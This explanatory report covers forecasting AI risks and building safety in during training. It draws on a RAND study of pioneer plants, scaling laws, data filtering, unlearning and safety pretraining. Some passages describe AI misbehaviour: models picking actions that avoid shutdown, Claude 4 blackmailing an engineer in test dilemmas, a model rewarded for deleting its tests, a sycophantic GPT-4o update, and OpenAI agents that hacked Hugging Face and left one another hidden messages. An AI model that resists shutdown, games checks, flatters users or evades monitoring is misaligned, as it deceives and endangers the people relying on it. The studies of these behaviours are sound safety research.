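Merrow, Phillips and Myers analysed 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants in the United States and Canada in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981). They worked at RAND, an American research institute, and Merrow later founded IPA, the consultancy behind the FEL Index. Most of the plants used some technology new to commercial production. The data came from 34 companies, which chose the plants themselves but were told not to pick one just because it had gone wrong.

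For 40 of the plants, the researchers compared 106 cost estimates with final costs, after removing the effects of inflation, strikes, new regulations and owners' decisions to build something bigger or smaller. Estimates from the research stage averaged 49% of the final cost. The most detailed estimates, from around the end of engineering design, averaged 93%.

For 43 plants, they also measured output in the second six months after start-up. Owners usually expected at least 85% of design capacity, but 22 plants fell short. The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94%, while the rest averaged 66%.

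Merrow and colleagues then fitted an equation to each outcome. Both start from a constant and add or subtract an amount for each factor:

| Factor | Estimate ÷ final cost | Output, % of design capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.122 | 85.77 |
| New technology | −0.00297 per 1% of the estimated cost | −9.69 per new process step |
| Lack of project definition (2 = full definition, 8 = none) | −0.0401 per point, or −0.0636 if the process is still in research and development | – |
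| Problems with impurities (0 to 5) | −0.02125 per point | – |
| Number of process steps | −0.01137 per step | – |
| Completeness of the estimate (0 to 100%) | +0.00111 per 1% | – |
| Heat and material balances known from earlier plants (0 to 100%) | – | +0.33 per 1% |
| Problems with waste handling (0 to 5) | – | −4.12 per point |
| Plant mainly processes solids | – | −17.91 |

The project definition score combines how far the engineering has progressed with how well the team knows the site, such as its soil and environmental requirements. To size the equipment, engineers need heat and material balances, which are calculations of the energy and material flowing through each step. If there are no figures from an earlier plant, engineers have to work them out from theory.

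A plant might have six process steps, half of its estimated cost in new technology, an impurity rating of 3 and an estimate that is 33% complete. If its definition score is 7 and the process is still in research, the first equation predicts that the estimate will be 43% of the final cost. If the score is 3 and the process has left research, it predicts 76%. If the plant ends up costing $200m, the owner would have expected about $87m at first and about $152m later.

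The equations explain 83% of the variation in cost accuracy and 90% of the variation in output. They would probably be less accurate for new plants, because the researchers chose the factors that best fitted these plants and did not test the equations on others. Company engineers also rated the problems with impurities and waste after the plants had been built, when they knew how the plants had turned out.

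### Does planning make a new process work?

The study by Merrow and colleagues doesn't establish whether planning makes a new plant more likely to work. Project definition is in their cost equation but not in their output equation, and it isn't among the 26 possible predictors of output they list, which range from the plant's size to problems with corrosion. They recorded definition separately for each cost estimate, so a plant with several estimates had several scores. They don't report comparing any of these scores with output.

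The cost equation shows that estimates get more accurate as a team learns more about its project. Many plants contributed several estimates, and the later ones had better definition because the design had advanced. The result therefore doesn't show that a company that plans more builds a cheaper plant.

Still, planning is likely to help less with the performance of a new technology. A soil survey can show what the foundations will need, but not how a hot mixture of oil and crushed rock will behave in a reactor that nobody has run. According to Merrow and colleagues, some problems usually escape even a thorough analysis, and design errors that engineers miss tend to appear only at start-up, though they often look obvious afterwards.

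If the same is true of AI, a developer could plan its budget, staff and computing power well and still be surprised by what the model does. A longer planning document wouldn't help much, because the missing information has to come from experiments.

The output equation does allow some foresight, though. Take a plant that processes liquids and has a waste rating of 2. With one new step and 80% of the balances known from earlier plants, its predicted output is 94% of capacity. With four new steps and 20% of the balances known, it is 45%. In the second case, the owner can tell that trouble is likely, though not which step will fail, and can allow more time and money for repairs.

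An AI developer could similarly count the new features of a training run, such as data sources, reward methods or access to tools. It would need records of many earlier runs to learn how much each new feature matters. Even without those records, it could avoid changing everything at once. Merrow and colleagues found that companies often introduced several new technologies in one plant when they could have introduced each separately.

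### What scaling laws predict

The most predictable feature of a language model is its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 25%, the loss on that word is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. At 50%, the loss would be about 0.69. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these word losses over a large body of text.

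A simple scaling law for the loss is:

L = E + a·C^(−b)

Here, L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, since nobody can predict every next word. The constants a and b describe how large the avoidable part of the loss is and how quickly it shrinks as C grows.

Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with ten times as much computing power as the one before, and measures losses of 2.700, 2.494 and 2.331. The first tenfold increase cut the loss by 0.206 and the second by 0.163, which is 79% as much. If the pattern continues, the next two increases will cut it by about 0.130 and 0.103. The developer can therefore predict a loss of about 2.10 for a model with 100 times the computing power of the largest one so far. (These invented figures correspond to E = 1.7, a = 1 and b = 0.1, with C measured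 in multiples of the smallest run.)

In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had made such a forecast for GPT-4, predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. But these forecasts hold only if the developer trains the large model in the same way as the small ones. A new data mixture or a different design can change all three constants.

### From average loss to a dangerous ability

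When a model's loss falls from 2.33 to 2.10, the typical probability it gives to the correct next word rises from about 10% to 12%. That change is little help in predicting whether the model can write ransomware. If one word in 100,000 of the test text belongs to attack code, and the model's loss on those words drops from 3 to 1, its skill with attack code has improved greatly, but this lowers the average loss by only 0.00002.

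Risk is also harder to foresee when a task has many steps. If a cyberattack takes 20 steps and a model completes each with 80% probability, it succeeds about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. A developer who tested only complete attacks might see almost no successes in smaller models and then a sudden jump in a larger one.

Researchers argued about such jumps for several years. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller models, appeared in larger ones and could not be predicted by extending the smaller models' results. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves. Developers should therefore score the individual steps of an attack as well as the whole, because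 progress on the steps can give early warning, though they still have to know which steps to test.

Forecasts of specific abilities have had some success. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But it also found that GPT-4 did very well on a task where earlier models had got worse as they grew, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted a poor result.

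In 2024, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI forecast the test scores of two models from a set of small models that together took about 1% as much computing power to train. The forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests, and off by an average of 6.9 points on four others. In the malicious-software example, where stronger safeguards become necessary at a score of 60%, a seven-point error would not change the decision if the forecast were 70%, but it could if the forecast were 57%. The errors would probably be larger for malicious-software tasks, because they are much longer than multiple-choice questions.

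A model that behaves badly once in a million conversations will usually pass a test of a few thousand. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of many prompts, even when that probability was tiny. They used the highest probabilities to forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many prompts. The method helps a developer decide whether to release a model, but it needs a trained model, so it can't replace a forecast made before training.

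Pretraining loss also does not reflect anything done to a model after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. They scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

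The same thing happened over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. A safety team that relied on loss alone would have expected little new danger in that period. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. That is probably a little too strong, given OpenAI's programming forecast. A list of dangerous abilities and the losses at which they appear would be far more useful to a risk analyst than loss alone, but no developer has published one.

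Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because what a model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the systems around it. But they also say that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. Those organisations may be missing dangers they could have foreseen.

### When the trend changes

Even the trend in loss can change quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data for METR and found a break in February 2026 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times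 as fast.

At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.13 in ten months, which would have taken about six years at the old rate. A planner who extended the old trend in January 2026 would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02 in those ten months. Any safeguards they scheduled for the early 2030s on that basis would have been needed in 2026.

Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces after GPT-4, which may affect comparisons with the oldest models.

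The break doesn't mean scaling laws have failed. They relate loss to computing power, while METR's lines relate it to the calendar. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against computing power. If computing power had kept growing at a steady rate and nothing else had changed, the formula would predict ever smaller falls in loss. So OpenAI probably found better methods, expanded its runs faster than before, or both.

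In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and gained two years of delayed improvements at once. gw presents this as the default explanation until someone offers a better one, not as an established fact. If it is right, OpenAI's staff could have foreseen the jump because they knew which improvements had been delayed, but outsiders could not, including the regulators and companies that have to prepare for new models.

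Loss may be more useful as a general warning than for predicting particular dangers. Pachocki proposes using it as a shared measure for safety standards. As Kaplan describes the idea, companies would agree on loss limits and not train past each one until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. This stage gate doesn't depend on predicting what the next model can do. But it could push companies towards reinforcement learning, where loss doesn't work as a warning, a problem that Lorica says Anthropic has raised.

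### The case for learning from release

If foresight is so limited, developers might do better to spend less on analysis and learn from experience. OpenAI has long argued for this approach, which it calls iterative deployment. A company releases a fairly weak model to a limited group, fixes what goes wrong, and only then releases a stronger model to more people. Users find problems that analysts would have missed, and the rest of society gets time to adapt.

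Evidence from industrial plants supports this view. Merrow and colleagues conclude that finishing the design of a new kind of plant greatly reduces the risk of cost growth, but that the crucial risks to performance remain until the plant is running well. They expect later plants of the same type to work much better because engineers will have real data instead of theory.

Observing frequent, minor harms is also cheaper than analyzing them before training. Suppose a new model sometimes gives wrong advice that costs a user $50,000, and the developer notices and corrects the problem after three cases. The loss is $150,000, compared with $2m for the analysis in the break-even example.

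This approach works when the early failures are small and the developer can see them. A criminal who has used a model to write ransomware won't report it. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a trial release of 10,000 conversations produces no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a billion conversations would produce about 300,000 failures.

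Sometimes the first failure is very expensive, and a developer that waits for it will learn a great deal, but only after the damage is done. If a hazard had a 2% chance of causing $500m of damage, early analysis would have an expected net benefit of 0.4 × (0.02 × 0.7 × $500m − $1m) − $2m = $0.4m, using the other values from the break-even example (d = 0.4, m = 0.7, E = $1m and F = $2m).

Gradual release also starts too late to catch some dangers. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during internal tests, before any release.

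Observation is therefore the better choice for harms that are common, visible and reversible, while analysis has to cover those that a company must not let happen even once. Early analysis also has to identify which harms belong in the second group, but that is much easier than predicting exactly what a model will do.

### Small runs before the large one

A trial run lets a developer learn some of what the full run would show, with less risk. The developer trains a smaller model, or trains the planned one for a short time, using the same data, rewards and tools. It then looks for bad behaviour, corrects the setup and updates the threat model before starting the large run. OpenAI's checks on smaller reinforcement learning runs in August served a similar purpose.

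In the break-even formula, a trial run adds to the cost of the analysis, F, but should also raise d. Each successful early measure in the original example saves $11.6m on average, so a trial run that raises d from 0.4 to 0.6 is worth 0.2 × $11.6m = $2.32m for that hazard alone. If the main run costs $200m, a trial using 1% of that budget would cost $2m, slightly less than it is worth. The trial would be worth more if it revealed several hazards or if its results also improved the model.

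Trial runs are probably best at finding mistakes in the setup. If the scoring code rewards a model for deleting its tests, even a fairly weak model may learn to do so within a few days. A small run can also show whether a data filter removes too much useful material, or whether the monitoring system works at all.

Small test runs are less reliable for predicting problems that appear only at full scale. A weak model may never find a subtle flaw in the scoring code that a stronger one would exploit at once. Some improvements in training methods also help little in small runs but much more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer who tested that design only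 in the small run would underestimate the final model's capabilities.

Industrial companies have the same problem with pilot plants, which are small versions of a planned plant. Merrow and colleagues found no relationship between using pilot plants and either the accuracy of cost estimates or the planned plant's performance, although missing data weakened the comparison. They advise building demonstration plants large enough to use full-size commercial equipment.

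An AI developer can't make a trial run that large without losing most of the savings, but it can increase the scale in steps. Going from 1% to 10% and then to 100% of the planned computing power gives the developer two chances to compare forecasts with results before the full run. The developer can also pause the large run at set points and test the partly trained model, as Campos and colleagues recommend. If the scores on malicious-software tasks are well above the forecast at the first pause, the developer needs to revise the threat model before continuing.

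These steps help only if the developer waits for the results. Merrow and colleagues warn that if a company designs its next plant before the first one is working, it probably loses much of what it could have learned. AI companies under competitive pressure may be tempted to do the same by starting the large run while the safety team is still studying the small one.

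## Is safety built in during training more durable than safety added later?

Safety built in during training is usually more durable when the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. A model that never learned about a subject is harder to make dangerous than one whose developer suppressed the knowledge afterwards. The evidence on behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, is more mixed. The effects of safety material in the pretraining data can survive later changes to the model, but material added near the end of training sometimes works almost as well.

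Researchers have tested this by training versions of a model that differ mainly in a safety measure or when it was applied. This makes the cause of any difference in results much clearer than in the studies of refineries and software projects. These experiments help estimate the break-even formula's m, the share of a loss that an early measure prevents. But most of the models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the effects may change with size.

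### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. For safety, they used fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any training document containing at least two terms from a list of telltale terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. In the second, a small classifier judged whether each flagged document was about the unwanted topics. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so it used only about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8%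 of the pretraining documents.

O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. After pretraining, they also applied "circuit breaking" to the unfiltered model, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material. Both methods greatly reduced the model's score on questions about the unwanted biology, with little effect on its general knowledge. At that point, filtering, the earlier measure, had no clear advantage. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions, but slightly worse when the model couldn't compare the possible answers.

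When the researchers retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, the models were substantially resistant to learning it throughout the 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the biology.

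This resistance would not stop a determined attacker. The retraining took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the biology test and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers and put each paper's abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking blocked many of these answers, but no combination of defences resisted both retraining and supplied text. A model with web search could also find the removed material, although a person could search for it too.

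The experiment tested models of only one size, which handled only text and weren't trained as chatbots. The questions tested factual knowledge, so the results don't show how much a filtered model would hinder someone doing laboratory work.

### Trying to make a model forget

Unlearning, which suppresses knowledge after pretraining, would help a developer who discovers a danger late. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test of whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. Researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and test it on the others. If the model had lost the facts, retraining it on some should do little to restore the rest. But with leading unlearning methods, models recovered more than 88% of the knowledge.

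*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, similarly concludes that a common group of methods suppresses knowledge rather than erasing it. The knowledge can return after a cleverly worded prompt or a little training on related but harmless text.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether suppression works better during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most heavily medical documents, 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

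They compared this with filtering alone, with a filter that hides individual tokens, and with unlearning applied to an already filtered model. The table shows their results for models with about one billion weights. The middle columns show how much worse the models were than an unfiltered model at predicting correct answers, so a higher loss is better for medicine but not for biology. The last column shows how much medical text it took to make a model predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

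| Method | Added loss, medicine | Added loss, biology | Retraining needed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Before retraining, the unlearned model showed the least medical knowledge, but the model with suppression during pretraining needed about 14 times as much text to recover that knowledge. A developer who tested both models only at the end of training would have picked the unlearned model, even though it was less durable.

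Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text, and filtering alone lasted for just 0.10 million. Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery differently from O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted 300 million tokens, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Glarou and Jaggi mainly measured how well models predicted medical text, and a model can probably improve at that partly by learning the text's vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer specific questions.

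### Putting good behaviour into pretraining

A developer can also use pretraining to teach a model how to behave. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did an early version of this with models of 124 million weights. In their most successful method, an automatic scorer marked each sentence of the training text as good or bad, for example by whether it was offensive. The model learned from both kinds, and the researchers then asked it to produce the good kind. The average offensiveness score of its output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

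They also trained models with labels on only the last half or the last tenth of the data. Models trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013 on a measure of how much personal information they revealed, compared with 0.0018 for the last half and 0.0023 for the last tenth. But the models that started earlier also saw more labelled text, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from starting early and how much came from more safety training.

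Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a model with 1.7 billion weights and a wider range of material. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had language models rewrite harmful ones to explain the danger. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, then turned those conversations into lessons about ethics. They also inserted warning tags into harmful text so that a search procedure could steer the model away from answers likely to lead to a tag.

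After pretraining, every model received conventional safety training, and nearly all attempts to get harmful answers failed. The researchers then trained the models on harmless school mathematics, as a customer might, and tried again:

| Pretraining data | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
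| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons about ethics | 20.0% |
| All of these, plus warning tags and steering | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without any harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. O'Brien and colleagues, whose own filtering succeeded, propose that filtering works for detailed scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small number of documents. In their account, complying with a harmful request is instead a general tendency that needs no special knowledge, and a model may have to recognise harm in order to refuse.

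Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the warning tags only after pretraining. After the mathematics training, about 30% of attacks succeeded against this version, compared with about 8% when the tags were in pretraining. However, they describe the late version as starting from standard pretraining, so it probably also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and lessons. Some of the gap may come from their absence rather than from the timing of the tags.

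*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models pick up behaviour from training text about AI. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights and added synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, that made up about 1% of the text. One model's documents described AI systems making good decisions in high-stakes situations, and another's described systems making bad ones. For a third model, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. They then had each model choose between two actions, where the bad one might help an AI avoid being shut down or gain resources.

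The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31%, and the good examples reduced it to 9%, while the bad examples raised it to 51%. On separate questions that had no matching documents, the good examples still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%. The difference remained after identical post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples.

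Adding the good examples throughout pretraining lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%. Each version was trained only once, so some of that drop could be chance. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools. The post-training didn't include the kind of reinforcement learning that leading developers use.

### When should the measure start?

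Introducing safety material at the start of training is not always best. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested the material from *Safety Pretraining* in models of the same size, introducing it at the start, after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens, or not at all. Before it was introduced, the models saw only safe text. After the harmless mathematics training, the model given the material from the 20% point was the safest in ordinary use.

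Here too, models that started safety training earlier saw more safety material. The researchers point out that the amount can't explain everything, because starting at the beginning didn't always give the best results. They suspect that a model needs some language and general knowledge before it can learn well from safety material, but they did not test this.

Glarou and Jaggi controlled the amount of suppression better. They began suppressing medical knowledge at the start of pretraining, 20% of the way through, or 60% of the way through, and spaced the suppression steps more closely after later starts so that every model received the same number. Later starts made the knowledge harder to restore. But in a model of about 500 million weights, suppressing from the beginning did less damage to biology and general knowledge and kept about 85% of the resistance to restoration. The best time to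 start therefore depends on how much useful ability the developer is willing to lose.

Tice and colleagues found that good examples could be added very late in training. After post-training, the model chose the bad action 13.2% of the time if it had seen the examples throughout pretraining, and 15.2% if it had seen them only in the final 1% of base-model training. Adding them late took about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

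That makes a large difference to how much compute a late repair takes. Each full training run took about 20,000 chip-hours. The late addition used one billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the whole run, so it would take roughly 36 chip-hours at the same compute per token. A developer who thought of this measure only after pretraining would lose little by adding it then. Properly applying a forgotten data filter, however, means repeating the run.

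### Later training can work well, or undo earlier work

The strongest evidence for adding safety later comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. While training Claude 4, the company found that the model sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how further training of Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, or of their base models, reduced this behaviour.

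Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the test, which cut its rate of bad actions only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of that material brought it to about 1%. They then matched this result with just three million tokens of conversations in which a person faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. These conversations were quite unlike the test. The model trained on them also did best in a broader audit of misbehaviour.

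In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a test with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. The researchers didn't pretrain a model on the same material from the start, so their results show that later training can generalise well, but not that it works better than earlier training.

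The order of training still matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values after pretraining but before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. The documents seem to have influenced how the models generalised from the examples.

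Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that this influence can be fragile. They invented a trading company in which an AI chooses a crew for each voyage, and trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about following the company's charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

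The researchers repeated the experiment but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that they favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, its answers still described the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to the model could easily have missed the change.

Models also generalized weakly from the charter documents to rules missing from the later examples. Models given examples of five of the seven rules learned those five perfectly, with or without the documents. For the other two rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Baines and colleagues note that AI companies may use better methods than the ones they could reconstruct from public information.

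Their results don't necessarily contradict those of Kutasov and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents encouraged, whereas the later examples in the trading experiment rewarded something else. A developer that puts safety material in early therefore has to check that later stages don't teach the opposite, particularly through flawed rewards.

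### What building it in costs

Durability matters most once a model's weights are public, because users can then retrain the model and switch off its filters. A developer that keeps the weights private can retest the model after each update and restore any safeguard that has weakened.

Such a developer can also respond to a new attack by changing a filter on requests or answers, which is easy to patch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that changing the training data takes large datasets, substantial computing power and access to the training process, while external filters and prompts need none of these. For a privately held model, a good filter on requests may therefore be the better first response, even if filtering the pretraining data would last longer.

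Whether filtering the data is worthwhile depends on what the developer would otherwise have to do. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/120 as much computing power as training the model. If the alternative is repeating the whole run, a chance of just under 1% that the hazard occurs would justify filtering, assuming that the data filter works and does no harm. If the developer would instead install an external filter in a day, filtering the data could save very little.

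Losing useful knowledge may be a bigger drawback of filtering than the extra computing power. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, removing medical documents increased the loss on biology by 0.44, about a third of the 1.27 increase on medicine. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens gives a better trade-off than removing whole documents. It still calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a classifier flags text related to a dangerous subject even when that text doesn't make a model more dangerous.

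If outsiders struggle to restore knowledge that was filtered out of the training data, a developer that removed too much may struggle as well, even though it has the original documents. For privately held models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to keep the sensitive material in a separate database that the model can access only in trusted users' sessions. This relies on the filtered model's ability to use information supplied in the prompt.

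### Choosing the right early measure

In these experiments, the hazard and the measure had already been chosen, so the results don't show that a team analysing risks before training would have chosen either correctly. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, built their list of filter terms from documents that came with the test and that they later used to retrain the models, so the filter closely matched the hazard being tested. A developer that filtered biology equally well but overlooked malicious software would get no protection against malicious software.

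Even when a risk analysis identifies the right hazard, the choice of measure can turn a net gain into a net loss. If losses are proportional to successful attacks, the full set of measures in *Safety Pretraining* prevents 78% of the loss, while keeping only the safest text increases it by 13%. With the other values from the break-even example unchanged, the full set produces a net gain of about $3.2m, and keeping only the safest text produces a net loss of about $3.3m. Both start at the beginning of pretraining, and before the experiment many people would have considered keeping only the safest text the obvious choice.

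O'Brien and colleagues were similarly surprised to find no convincing benefit from teaching a model false information about dangerous biology. They had expected this to protect the model better than filtering alone, but the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 shows how hard it can be to choose safety training before there is a model to study. Most of the safety training consisted of conversations without tool use. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mainly used for chat, but it didn't prepare Claude 4 to act on its own. Planners might have spotted this gap by asking how people would use the new model.

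Finding the remedy would have been harder. Even with the finished model, Kutasov and colleagues were at first unsure whether the behaviour came from faulty safety training, other parts of the training, or a gap in what the safety training covered. They settled on the gap only after running experiments. The most obvious solution, training on examples like the test, did little until they added reasons, and it generalised less well than training on the advice. A plan written before Claude 4 could easily have included the weaker solution.

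Their findings came too late for Claude 4's original training, but Anthropic used them in its models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. A developer can use what it learns from repairing one model to analyze risks before training the next, if the next model fails in similar ways.

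## What do the incidents and delayed releases of 2025 and 2026 show?

In four prominent cases, people in the industry knew about the kind of hazard involved before it caused trouble. The developer usually lacked a test for it or a safeguard in the right place. More work before training could plausibly have helped, but cases that drew attention because something went wrong can't show how often it would help.

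### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

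The release finished on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. Staff changed the model's written instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The harm is hard to estimate. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update had led one in 100,000 of them to a harmful decision, that would be 5,000 people.

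The fault arose in post-training. OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model rewarded for their approval can learn to agree too much.

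Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests and let a small number of users try the update. The results were mostly good, but none of the tests in the launch process tracked sycophancy. The user trial measured whether people liked the model, and flattery can improve a model's score on that measure. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

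OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a hazard. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The obvious early step was to write a sycophancy test before adding the new reward and decide which score would stop the launch.

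A test might not have been enough. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the trial liked it. OpenAI therefore had trouble both finding the hazard and acting on the warning. It has since promised to block launches over this kind of behaviour even if the only evidence is testers' judgement.

### The Hugging Face incident and two pauses

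*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face and four other services when they reached outside systems during internal tests in July 2026. OpenAI staff later said that AI agents had been working together for months before the break-in and leaving one another messages that the company didn't know about, so there had been plenty of time to notice that something was wrong.

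OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, mainly internal use of its best models and its leading reinforcement learning runs. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. Its employees had already warned about security, so the general hazard was no surprise. A threat model for the tests would have had to cover what a model with hacking skills could reach if the isolation failed. That analysis could have led to the stronger isolation and wider monitoring that OpenAI introduced afterwards.

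The repair interrupted a lot of research. OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research systems, then checked each type of work before letting it restart. After the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting for more secure systems, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost between $4m and $15m.

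The incident did not cause all of this delay. In the same weeks, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company cites both as reasons for slowing down. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Attributing the whole pause to the incident would overstate how much delay better planning for the tests could have prevented.

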